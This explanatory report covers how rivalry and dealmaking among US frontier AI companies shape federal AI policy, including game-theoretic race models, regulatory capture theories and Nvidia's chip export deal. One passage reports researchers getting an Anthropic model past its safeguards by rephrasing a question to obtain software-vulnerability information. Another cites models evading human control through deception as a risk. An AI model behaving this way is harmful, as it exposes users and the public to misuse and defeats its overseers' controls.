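# How Competition and Dealmaking Among US AI Companies Shape Federal AI Policy

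## The companies, the federal bodies and the ways rules are made

The United States has no general law on the safety of its most capable artificial-intelligence (AI) systems. Federal officials set the terms piece by piece, through executive orders, contracts and voluntary agreements, and work out much of the content with the companies concerned. These companies are the few frontier developers, firms that train AI models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) at or near the highest level of capability. They bargain with the government while competing hard with one another.

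### The companies and what they compete for

OpenAI began the present contest when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Its closest rival, Anthropic, was founded in 2021 by researchers who left OpenAI to focus on AI safety, and sells its Claude models mostly to businesses. Google and Meta also train frontier models, though their advertising businesses are much larger. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, trains them through a division that was once a separate company, xAI. Microsoft and Amazon develop models too, but their larger role is renting out the data centres that run other companies' models. Nvidia designs many of the chips in those data centres and sells to most of these companies. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, and the company had reinstated him by 23 November, as Dotson reported in *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026).

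Anthropic now leads OpenAI in sales, having moved ahead in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). Anthropic's run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to the company's share prospectus, cited in Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier and a fifth below what the company had hoped for, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). OpenAI responds that its advertising business is growing quickly and that it sees large opportunities in cybersecurity.

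Run rates make a company's revenue look higher after a good month, and the two companies calculate them differently. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscriptions. Its ordinary accounting revenue for the third quarter was $16.956 billion, or roughly $68 billion a year. The two companies rank in the same order even on that lower figure.

Anthropic and OpenAI are much closer in model quality. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) gave both companies a model score of 174 in late November. Customers can also switch quickly. Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI roughly tripled its run rate in the year to August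 and still fell behind. Insiders blamed its lack of growth in the autumn largely on one disappointing release, GPT-6.2. Companies in this market therefore have good reason to worry about the next model, whether it is their own or a rival's.

The computing power needed to train and run models costs more than even these revenues cover, so the developers compete for capital too. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026); SpaceX had raised an initial $75 billion in June. Parekh put Anthropic's computing commitments at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. Much of this money moves among competitors. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, counted at least $269 billion that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing, and all three resell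 its models. Amazon and Google each hold Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

An episode in June 2026 showed how awkward these ties can be. Amazon researchers reportedly found that rephrasing a question could get Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, to give out information on software vulnerabilities. They took the finding to the White House. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, gave two readings of Amazon's actions. Amazon may have been alarmed, and according to some reports it warned Anthropic first. But it also sells rival models, and one analyst she quoted thought a setback for the front-runner did Amazon little harm. Anthropic called the flaws minor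 and said competing models could provide the same information.

The companies also compete for staff and government work. Anthropic itself was founded by people who left another laboratory. The Pentagon announced in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer rely on a single provider. Other developers can bid for any work Anthropic loses there.

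### The federal bodies

The White House is central to federal AI policy. The president signs executive orders, and his staff call companies in for meetings. Companies regularly deal with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led by Michael Kratsios. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) describes a roundtable at which Kratsios and energy officials met representatives of 24 technology companies. In August 2026, a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others produced a framework for reviewing new models, which the administration kept private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy advocates asked the president to publish the framework.

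The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers and has no power of its own to stop a release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give it early access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The department also administers export controls, which are mandatory.

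Two security agencies have more influence than their names suggest. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects government networks. Under an executive order of June 2026, its director decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to qualify for the voluntary pre-release review. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, is a major customer and can declare a supplier a national security risk.

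The Federal Trade Commission acts against deceptive business practices and, with the Justice Department, enforces antitrust law, the laws against cartels and monopolies. Its views therefore matter when rival developers want to make agreements with each other.

Congress holds the strongest power but has used it least. Its work on frontier AI so far consists largely of drafts, including *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office dated 2 June 2026.

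### Four ways of setting terms

A **statute** needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Agencies and courts can enforce it against companies that never agreed to it. Undoing it takes another statute or a court ruling that it is unconstitutional. A statute is also the surest way for federal law to displace state law, which is called preemption. Congress has not passed a statute on frontier safety, but officials can still use older laws on exports and procurement against a single AI company. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an export control, so it did not need a vote in Congress.

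An **executive order** is a binding instruction from the president to federal agencies. It affects companies only where the Constitution or an existing statute already gives the government some power over them, and a court can set aside an order that goes further. A president can issue an order quickly and cancel any predecessor's order just as quickly.

A **contract** binds the government and one supplier. Either can sue the other for breach, but a federal agency can usually end the contract for its own convenience, and the supplier can then mostly recover only money. The public may never see the terms. Still, a contract can settle questions that no statute addresses, such as what the military may do with a model.

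A contract dispute can also lead an agency to use its other powers. In late February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, PPC Land (2026) reported. Anthropic went to court, and a federal judge blocked the designation the next month. In August the court ruled it unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a guide for investors.

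A **voluntary agreement** or commitment depends on a company keeping its word. Either side can withdraw, and no agency can fine a developer for doing so. The Federal Trade Commission can in principle act when a broken public promise has misled consumers, but that route is slow and uncertain, and many safety promises are too vague to support a case.

How voluntary such an agreement is depends on what happens to a company that declines. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in PPC Land, expected the leading US laboratories to take part in the June 2026 review, if only to prevent more invasive rules. Craig McDonogh, a consultant quoted in the same outlet, expected companies that do little testing to stay out and face no consequences. Both may well be right, since a developer with government customers and a public share price has far more to lose by refusing than a small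 developer does.

### From the 2023 commitments to the AI Action Plan

The Biden administration started with promises. On 21 July 2023 it brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to announce eight commitments. According to the fact sheet, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies undertook to:

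- test their systems for security before release, partly with independent experts, against dangers that include biological and cyber risks;
- share information on managing AI risks with one another, governments, civil society and academics;
- invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and insiders;
- help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities;
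- develop watermarks or other means of telling users that content is AI-generated;
- report publicly on what their systems can do, where they fail, and which uses are appropriate;
- give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with great social problems, from cancer to climate change.

The promise on testing had the most substance. In the companies' fuller text, it covered "internal and external red-teaming" (simulated attacks and misuse). But *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a note by the law firm WilmerHale, pointed out that many AI companies already did this. The last item on the list required little beyond the companies' normal business. The fact sheet set no deadlines, gave no thresholds for passing a test and named nobody to check compliance. It did promise an executive order and an effort to pass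 bipartisan legislation.

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Its subjects included labour, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. The key term for frontier developers was "dual-use foundation model", defined as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that met these criteria still counted if it had safeguards. Biden gave the Commerce Department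 270 days to produce guidelines for testing such models. He also told agencies to promote competition, including by "stopping unlawful collusion" and monitoring how dominant firms used chips, computing power and data.

The order also required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, and Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to impose this duty. The order still "leaned heavily on voluntary commitments", according to an AFP report in Aletihad (2026). Congress did not pass the legislation, so the whole structure depended on who was president.

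President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration called the order's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome". On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to write an action plan. They published the plan on 23 July 2025.

The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommends actions for federal agencies and does not bind companies. It focuses mainly on deregulation, recommending that agencies find and repeal rules that hold AI back, consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funds, and review Federal Trade Commission investigations and orders that might burden AI companies. It also recommends that agencies contract only with large language model developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

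The plan still gave CAISI a role in evaluating models and researching how to control them, and it acknowledged that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. The administration had ended the reporting requirement but kept an office that could test models with developers' consent. In June 2026, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview was finding thousands of unknown software flaws, Trump signed an order reviving pre-release access on a voluntary basis. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the review period fell from 90 days in the draft to 30 in the signed order.

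### The main events of 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late February | The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | PPC Land |
| March | The White House proposes a national legislative framework that includes preemption of state AI laws | PPC Land |
| Late March | A federal judge blocks the designation of Anthropic | PPC Land |
| April | Anthropic releases Mythos Preview to selected cybersecurity partners | PPC Land |
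| 5 May | News breaks that Google, Microsoft and xAI will let CAISI test models before release | Washington Examiner |
| 2 June | President Trump signs the order on voluntary pre-release review | Semafor |
| 2 June | Date of the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act | Rep. Obernolte's office |
| 12 June | Anthropic announces that an export control is forcing it to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline | Roytburg |
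| 4 August | A White House meeting with AI companies yields an unpublished review framework | Nolan |
| 27 August | A federal court rules the designation of Anthropic unlawful retaliation | *Anthropic IPO Preview* |
| 9 September | Policy advocates ask the president to publish the review framework | *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* |
| 29 September | President Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments | White House |
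| November | The midterm elections bring a backlash against the AI industry | Milwaukee Sun |

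## Why rivals may cut safety even when none of them wants to

A company can believe that rushing AI development is dangerous and still have good reason to hurry. If it spends three more months on safety tests, a competitor may use the time to release a better model and take its customers. Researchers call this pressure a race dynamic, and it affects which federal rules the companies will accept.

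### A simple model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a small mathematical model that later work on the subject still builds on. They wrote it at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, long before today's companies were competing for customers. The rules are as follows:

- There are *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI.
- Chance gives each team a capability *c*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ.
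- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds a rival winning. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

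Skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can gain a lot of ground by skimping on safety when μ is small.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all the teams are in the same position. We can therefore look for a safety level *s* that no team would want to depart from alone (a Nash equilibrium). When all *n* teams choose that level, each wins with probability 1/*n*.

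If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, it overtakes its best rival in the cases where it would have lost by less than ε. Since its capability is spread evenly over a range of length μ, the chance of this is ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the expected gain from cutting safety is ε*se*/μ.

The cost comes in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*. A disaster is now more likely by ε in those cases, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. At the equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

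*se*/μ = 1/*n*, and so *s* = μ/(*ne*), or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result. With μ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses *s* = 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. If *e* falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, and five teams double theirs to 0.4.

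Each of the two teams in the first example wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If a rule required both to keep *s* at 0.6 or above, they would settle at exactly 0.6, because both would still like to go a little lower. Each would still win half the time, but its expected payoff would rise to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

A team that moved to 0.6 while its rival stayed at 0.5 would win only 40.5% of the time, and its payoff would fall to 0.243. A firm may therefore welcome a rule that applies to every firm but refuse to follow it alone.

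This refusal makes sense only if the rival keeps its safety level unchanged. A rival that saw the first team commit to 0.6 would do best to raise its own safety to about 0.56, because it would have a better chance of winning and so more to lose from a disaster. The first team would then get about 0.277, which is better than 0.25. But the rival would get 0.302, so each team would rather the other went first.

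### What happens when the teams know more

One might expect better information to make the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that it did the opposite. These are the chances of disaster with μ = 1 and *e* = 1:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

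A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety more when that capability is low, because it needs the advantage. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If it chose more safety than that, the second team could gain by choosing less. With two teams and μ = 1, the average lead is one third, so average safety is also one third.

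Anthropic and OpenAI both take some safety precautions, but taken literally, the model implies they would take none, because their AI systems score about equally. The model therefore leaves out something important. It has a single finish line and no customers, courts or regulators, and its teams cannot make agreements or respond to what a rival did last time.

### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, add back some of these omitted factors in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They treat safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to gain by not cooperating. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable level of spending on safety, and companies can still compete over everything else.

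They name five conditions that help:

- **High trust:** each company thinks the others will probably cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** all of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- **Low exposure:** a company that cooperates alone does not lose much.
- **Low advantage:** a company that cheats on the others does not gain much.
- **Shared downside:** all of them suffer if nobody cooperates.

The race model can put numbers on these. Suppose the two teams may choose only between 0.5 and 0.6. The payoffs to the first team are:

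| | Rival chooses 0.5 | Rival chooses 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Team chooses 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.2975 |
| Team chooses 0.6 | 0.243 | 0.300 |

Each team does best by matching the other's choice. But a team that wrongly trusts its rival loses 0.007, while one that wrongly distrusts it loses only 0.0025. A team should therefore choose a safety level of 0.6 only if it is at least 74% sure that its rival will too. Two teams that both prefer the safer outcome can easily fail to reach it because they don't trust each other enough. And if they are free to choose any level, each would gain slightly by cutting its safety to 0.56 while the other stayed at 0.6, so someone has to check that both stay at 0.6.

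Drug companies gain a lot from reaching the market early, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and the risk of losing customers make safety failures expensive. They expected all three to be weaker in AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and its developer may not be able to either. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, and a company could not pay the damages from a large enough disaster.

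Industries have sometimes policed themselves. Askell and colleagues compare the US nuclear industry's inspection body, which most observers consider fairly successful, with a weaker programme in the chemicals industry. The nuclear body may have worked better because it has an agreement with a federal regulator that can impose real sanctions. The voluntary AI commitments of 2023 had no similar backing.

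Askell and colleagues also qualify their main assumption, that being first is worth a lot. Companies that arrive later can learn from the leader's mistakes, and in some markets they do better than the leader. If this turned out to be true of AI, companies would have much less reason to cut safety for speed.

### Speed, secrecy and the number of rivals

In the 2013 model, a single choice sets both safety and speed, so a minimum level of safety also slows the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the two. In its model, three companies each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe caused by any one of them wipes out all three, but arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize.

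Gan calculates how much an extra month's delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. With *N* companies, the required reduction is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of what the companies stand to gain. With Gan's numbers, this is 8.3% a month, of which 7.5 percentage points come from the contest for the prize. If the companies chose a common pace to maximise their joint payoff, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

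The three companies therefore race through the critical period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. If only one company slowed to that pace, its rivals would cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the one under the common rule.

These numbers are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ to make the companies race at the assumed speed, so the strength of the contest is partly an assumption. If the starting figure is 25%, the common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

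Another of Gan's results is a bigger problem for regulators who want to require safety work without limiting speed. When he raised every company's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the companies raced harder, and the risk fell only to 53.6%.

More competitors generally make safety worse. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work about as well as people. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms shift toward speed. Past a critical number of firms, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

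Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their setup, two profit-seeking firms continuously adjust their speed in response to each other. Safety knowledge improves at its own steady rate, and when the leading AI model gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. The firms race if this risk is low, but if it is high enough, racing is no longer stable and they can hold back without government intervention.

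In between, either outcome can last, and one firm cannot reach the safer one by slowing down alone. In one worked example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it also races. That small loss is enough to keep both firms racing.

Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about secrecy. If firms can hide their newest models for a while, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. The conclusions differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close only makes them more afraid of losing, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing and can punish a rival they see speeding up. Real companies release model after model, so Fudenberg and Koh's setup seems closer to their situation.

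There is a little evidence on how people behave in such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The participants were not running companies, but the result suggests watching the developers that are losing ground at least as closely as the leader.

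### Customers and the "race to the top"

Customers can give companies a reason to make AI safer. A travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancellations will lose business, so it has a reason to pay for a more reliable model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this kind of market and finds that competing businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. The company that supplies the AI model may invest too little, because it captures only part of the benefit. The analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks, where customers are a much weaker check because most of the victims would be other people.

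Anthropic's strategy depends on safety being good for business. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the aim as a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a company can build carefully and still succeed, so that its rivals have to compete on safety too. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credited this focus on safety with helping the company win large business customers, and Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI in sales. It is hard to know how much safety contributed to that, since customers also buy Claude because it is good at their work.

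One company's example has a weaker effect on its rivals. *Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that competition makes companies fix faults that annoy their customers. But Anthropic often cites its frontier safety framework, a published policy on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, as proof that others follow its lead, and Meta didn't publish one until 17 months after Anthropic did. The essay's main objection is that a good example cannot make *every* developer safe enough, and one careless developer may be enough to cause serious harm. This fits fairly well with the models above, in which rivals respond to one company's restraint by moving only part of the way toward it.

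Amodei now thinks that investing in safety is not enough and that the companies must also slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A slower race could benefit the leader, which is a reason to be careful about letting it write the rules but doesn't make the argument for common rules wrong.

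### The argument about China

Even a rule that bound every US company would not bind their Chinese competitors, so opponents of restraint say that slowing down at home would give China the lead. Fudenberg and Koh list the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen among those who have argued that a rival will press ahead if one side slows. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner calling hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". In September, Leavy (2026) sided with President Trump on the subject in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

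Anthropic makes part of the same argument in a paper on the US and China in 2028, writing that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage in computing power. Amodei says that if democracies don't build the technology, it will end up in authoritarian hands. The company wants to keep the lead over China and use some of it for safety, while Leavy thinks a slowdown would give up that lead.

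The case against slowing down holds only if China is close enough to overtake the United States during the delay and is unwilling to slow down as well. A temporary lead must also bring some lasting power over other countries.

Amodei wrote in January that China was "several years behind" in making frontier chips in quantity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). If he is right, and if chips decide the race, a delay of some months would use up only a small part of the US lead. How China would act under an agreement is harder to judge. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported that China called the September proposals for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic". That is discouraging, but China was responding to an American proposal, and its response is little evidence of what it would do under an agreement that it had helped to write and could check.

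*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) focuses on the last assumption. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities the United States must lead in, by how much, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI does become powerful enough to outweigh all of these, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

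In the race model, the claim that a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe means that enmity, *e*, is close to 1. Higher enmity leads both sides to take fewer precautions, so believing the claim could make a disaster more likely even if it is true.

A larger lead has the opposite effect, since a team that is well ahead can be careful without falling behind. This is the best argument for Anthropic's position. However, a US lead over China does not put any US company ahead of its US rivals. Even if China were ten years behind, OpenAI would still have to compete with Anthropic. Models with only two players tend to leave out this domestic rivalry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the contest as a symmetric race between two sides, but acknowledges that private companies may be players in their own right.

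## What companies and the government trade with each other

The race models suggest that a rule binding all developers could benefit each of them, but Congress has not written one. Instead, companies and officials bargain over specific things each wants from the other.

### What each side has to offer

Officials can offer a company:

- contracts, which bring in revenue and reassure other customers;
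- export licences, without which a chipmaker cannot legally sell its better AI chips to China;
- permits for data centres and the power plants that supply them;
- support for relief from state law, although only Congress can grant this reliably;
- public approval, such as a place beside the president at a signing ceremony.

The government can withhold or withdraw any of the benefits it offers companies. It can also hurt a company directly, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. If a company gives in to a threat, the government gets what it wants without giving anything in return.

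Companies have their own list:

- early access to unreleased models, which officials cannot test without the developer's help;
- low prices, such as the $1 that OpenAI and Anthropic each asked federal agencies to pay for their chatbots in August 2025;
- pledges to invest in the United States, which a president can present as his own achievement;
- political support, including campaign money;
- promises about safety, which let officials show that they have acted without passing a law.

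Companies and officials often give up very little in these trades. A company may promise tests that it already runs. An official who grants a risky export licence won't personally bear the consequences if it goes wrong. A deal can therefore benefit both sides and still be bad for everyone else.

### Five theories of the bargain

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known explanation for this in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. A favourable rule may bring a few companies a lot of money while costing each consumer too little to be worth a fight, so only the companies organise. Economists call the result capture. Stigler's theory predicts that rules will follow what the best-organised industry wants, and that established companies will use them to keep newcomers out. It gives less guidance when two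 well-organised industries want opposite things.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that moral campaigners also shape regulation. Baptists supported American laws against Sunday alcohol sales on principle, while bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal drink when the shops were shut. Yandle expected a rule to last when it had both kinds of supporter, since one supplies a respectable reason and the other has money at stake. He expected the details to tend to suit the bootleggers. In AI policy, the same company can have both motives, so the fact that Anthropic would profit from a safety rule wouldn't show that its worries about safety are false.

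A company can even gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose every developer had to buy a safety audit for $5 million a year. At its third-quarter sales rate, Anthropic would spend less than 0.01% of its annual revenue on the audit, while a start-up with $50 million in annual revenue would spend 10%. The theory predicts that large companies will support rules with high fixed costs.

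Critics accuse Anthropic of supporting regulation that would hurt its competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, said in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) that regulation benefits a company "because it hinders your competitors". Others have accused Anthropic of lobbying to ban open-weights models, which anyone can download and run without paying a developer like Anthropic. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, denied this in July (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities*). A fairly good test of such charges is whether the company also supports exempting small developers, because an exemption removes much of the advantage that regulation would give the company over them.

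John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett studied voluntary restraint by companies in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies first decide how far to restrain themselves, and the public then decides whether to spend time and money pushing for a law. A company may do just enough to persuade people that pushing for one isn't worth it. They found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals more where conservation groups had more members, and so where a law was a more serious threat. We should therefore expect companies to make pledges when legislation looks likely and lose interest when it doesn't.

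*Regulation by Deal* (2009), by the legal scholars Steven Davidoff and David Zaring, describes how US officials acted as dealmakers during the 2008 financial crisis. They arranged the sale of one failing bank and took over most of the insurer AIG, negotiating each rescue separately and stretching their existing legal powers to fit it. If AI policy works the same way, terms will differ from company to company, and officials may work out the legal justification after they make a deal. Few people will challenge a deal in court, because the company most directly affected has agreed to it.

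### When it pays to sign a pledge

A small example illustrates the reasoning of Maxwell and his colleagues. If a proposed safety statute would cost a company 10 and has a 40% chance of passing, the company's expected cost is 0.4 × 10 = 4.

The company can also sign a voluntary pledge. Keeping the pledge costs 2, but it reassures Congress and lowers the statute's chance of passing to 10%. The total expected cost is then 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3. The company should sign this pledge, or any pledge with the same effect that costs less than 3.

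A pledge makes financial sense for a company only if the threat of a statute is serious. If the statute had only a 15% chance of passing without the pledge and a 10% chance with it, the company would pay 2 to save an expected 0.5. A company that signed under a serious threat faces much the same calculation after the bill fails, because keeping the pledge still costs money but there is no longer a statute to prevent.

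Suppose the statute would be worth 20 to the public. Lowering its chance of passing by 30 percentage points reduces the expected benefit to the public by 0.3 × 20 = 6, so the public gains only if the pledge is worth more than 6 to it. The company signs either way, because it doesn't weigh the public's benefit. If the pledge only describes what the company was already doing, the public loses nearly the full 6.

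Campaigning for the statute also takes resources. If its supporters would have spent 3 on the campaign and the pledge lets them stop, the pledge needs to be worth only 3. Because of this saving, Maxwell and his colleagues could find conditions under which self-regulation leaves everyone better off.

Each company would prefer that the others sign voluntary commitments and bear the burden while it benefits from the lower risk of a statute. A White House ceremony can reduce this problem because officials can ask all the companies to sign on the same day. The accord of September 2026 may be an example. *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026) described it as voluntary safeguards, company-led testing and outside reviews in place of new federal mandates. But nobody can observe how likely Congress was to pass a statute without the accord, so it is hard to say how much the companies gained.

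### Nvidia buys its way back into China

Nvidia's bargain over exports is easier to examine, since money changed hands and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has described the haggling under oath.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia designed weaker chips that met the rules, including the H20, but in April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20 too. Four months later, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for export licences (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*). President Trump said that if he was going to allow the sales, he wanted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to "pay us as a country something".

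In December 2025, after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell a much more powerful chip, the H200. Huang described the negotiations to two House committees a year later, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). He said Trump first asked for 50% of the sales. Huang suggested 15%, the rate Nvidia had already agreed to for the H20, and then accepted Trump's decision on 25%. He called the chance to compete in China "a big gift" and estimated that the market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year.

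The administration then had to find a legal form for the deal. On 14 January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips. The next day the Commerce Department replaced its near-automatic refusal of H200 licences with case-by-case review, on condition that an independent laboratory in the United States tested the chips. The chips are made in Taiwan, so Nvidia must import them into the United States for the test, and it owes the tariff when they arrive.

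| | August 2025 deal | January 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Main Nvidia chip | H20 | H200 |
| Government's share | 15% of China revenue | 25% of the chips' value |
| How the government collects | Agreement with the company | Import tariff |
| Route to China | From Taiwan | From Taiwan through the United States |

### Whether the payment is legal

Former officials questioned the first deal within days, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). The tariff resolved some of their objections but created new ones.

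The plainest objection to the tariff is that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government to charge a fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence. Vivian Dong, a lawyer at an advocacy group on science and technology safety, thinks the tariff is such a fee, collected by customs officers instead of licensing officers. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, cites Trump's remark that "we're allowing them to do it" while the United States gets 25%.

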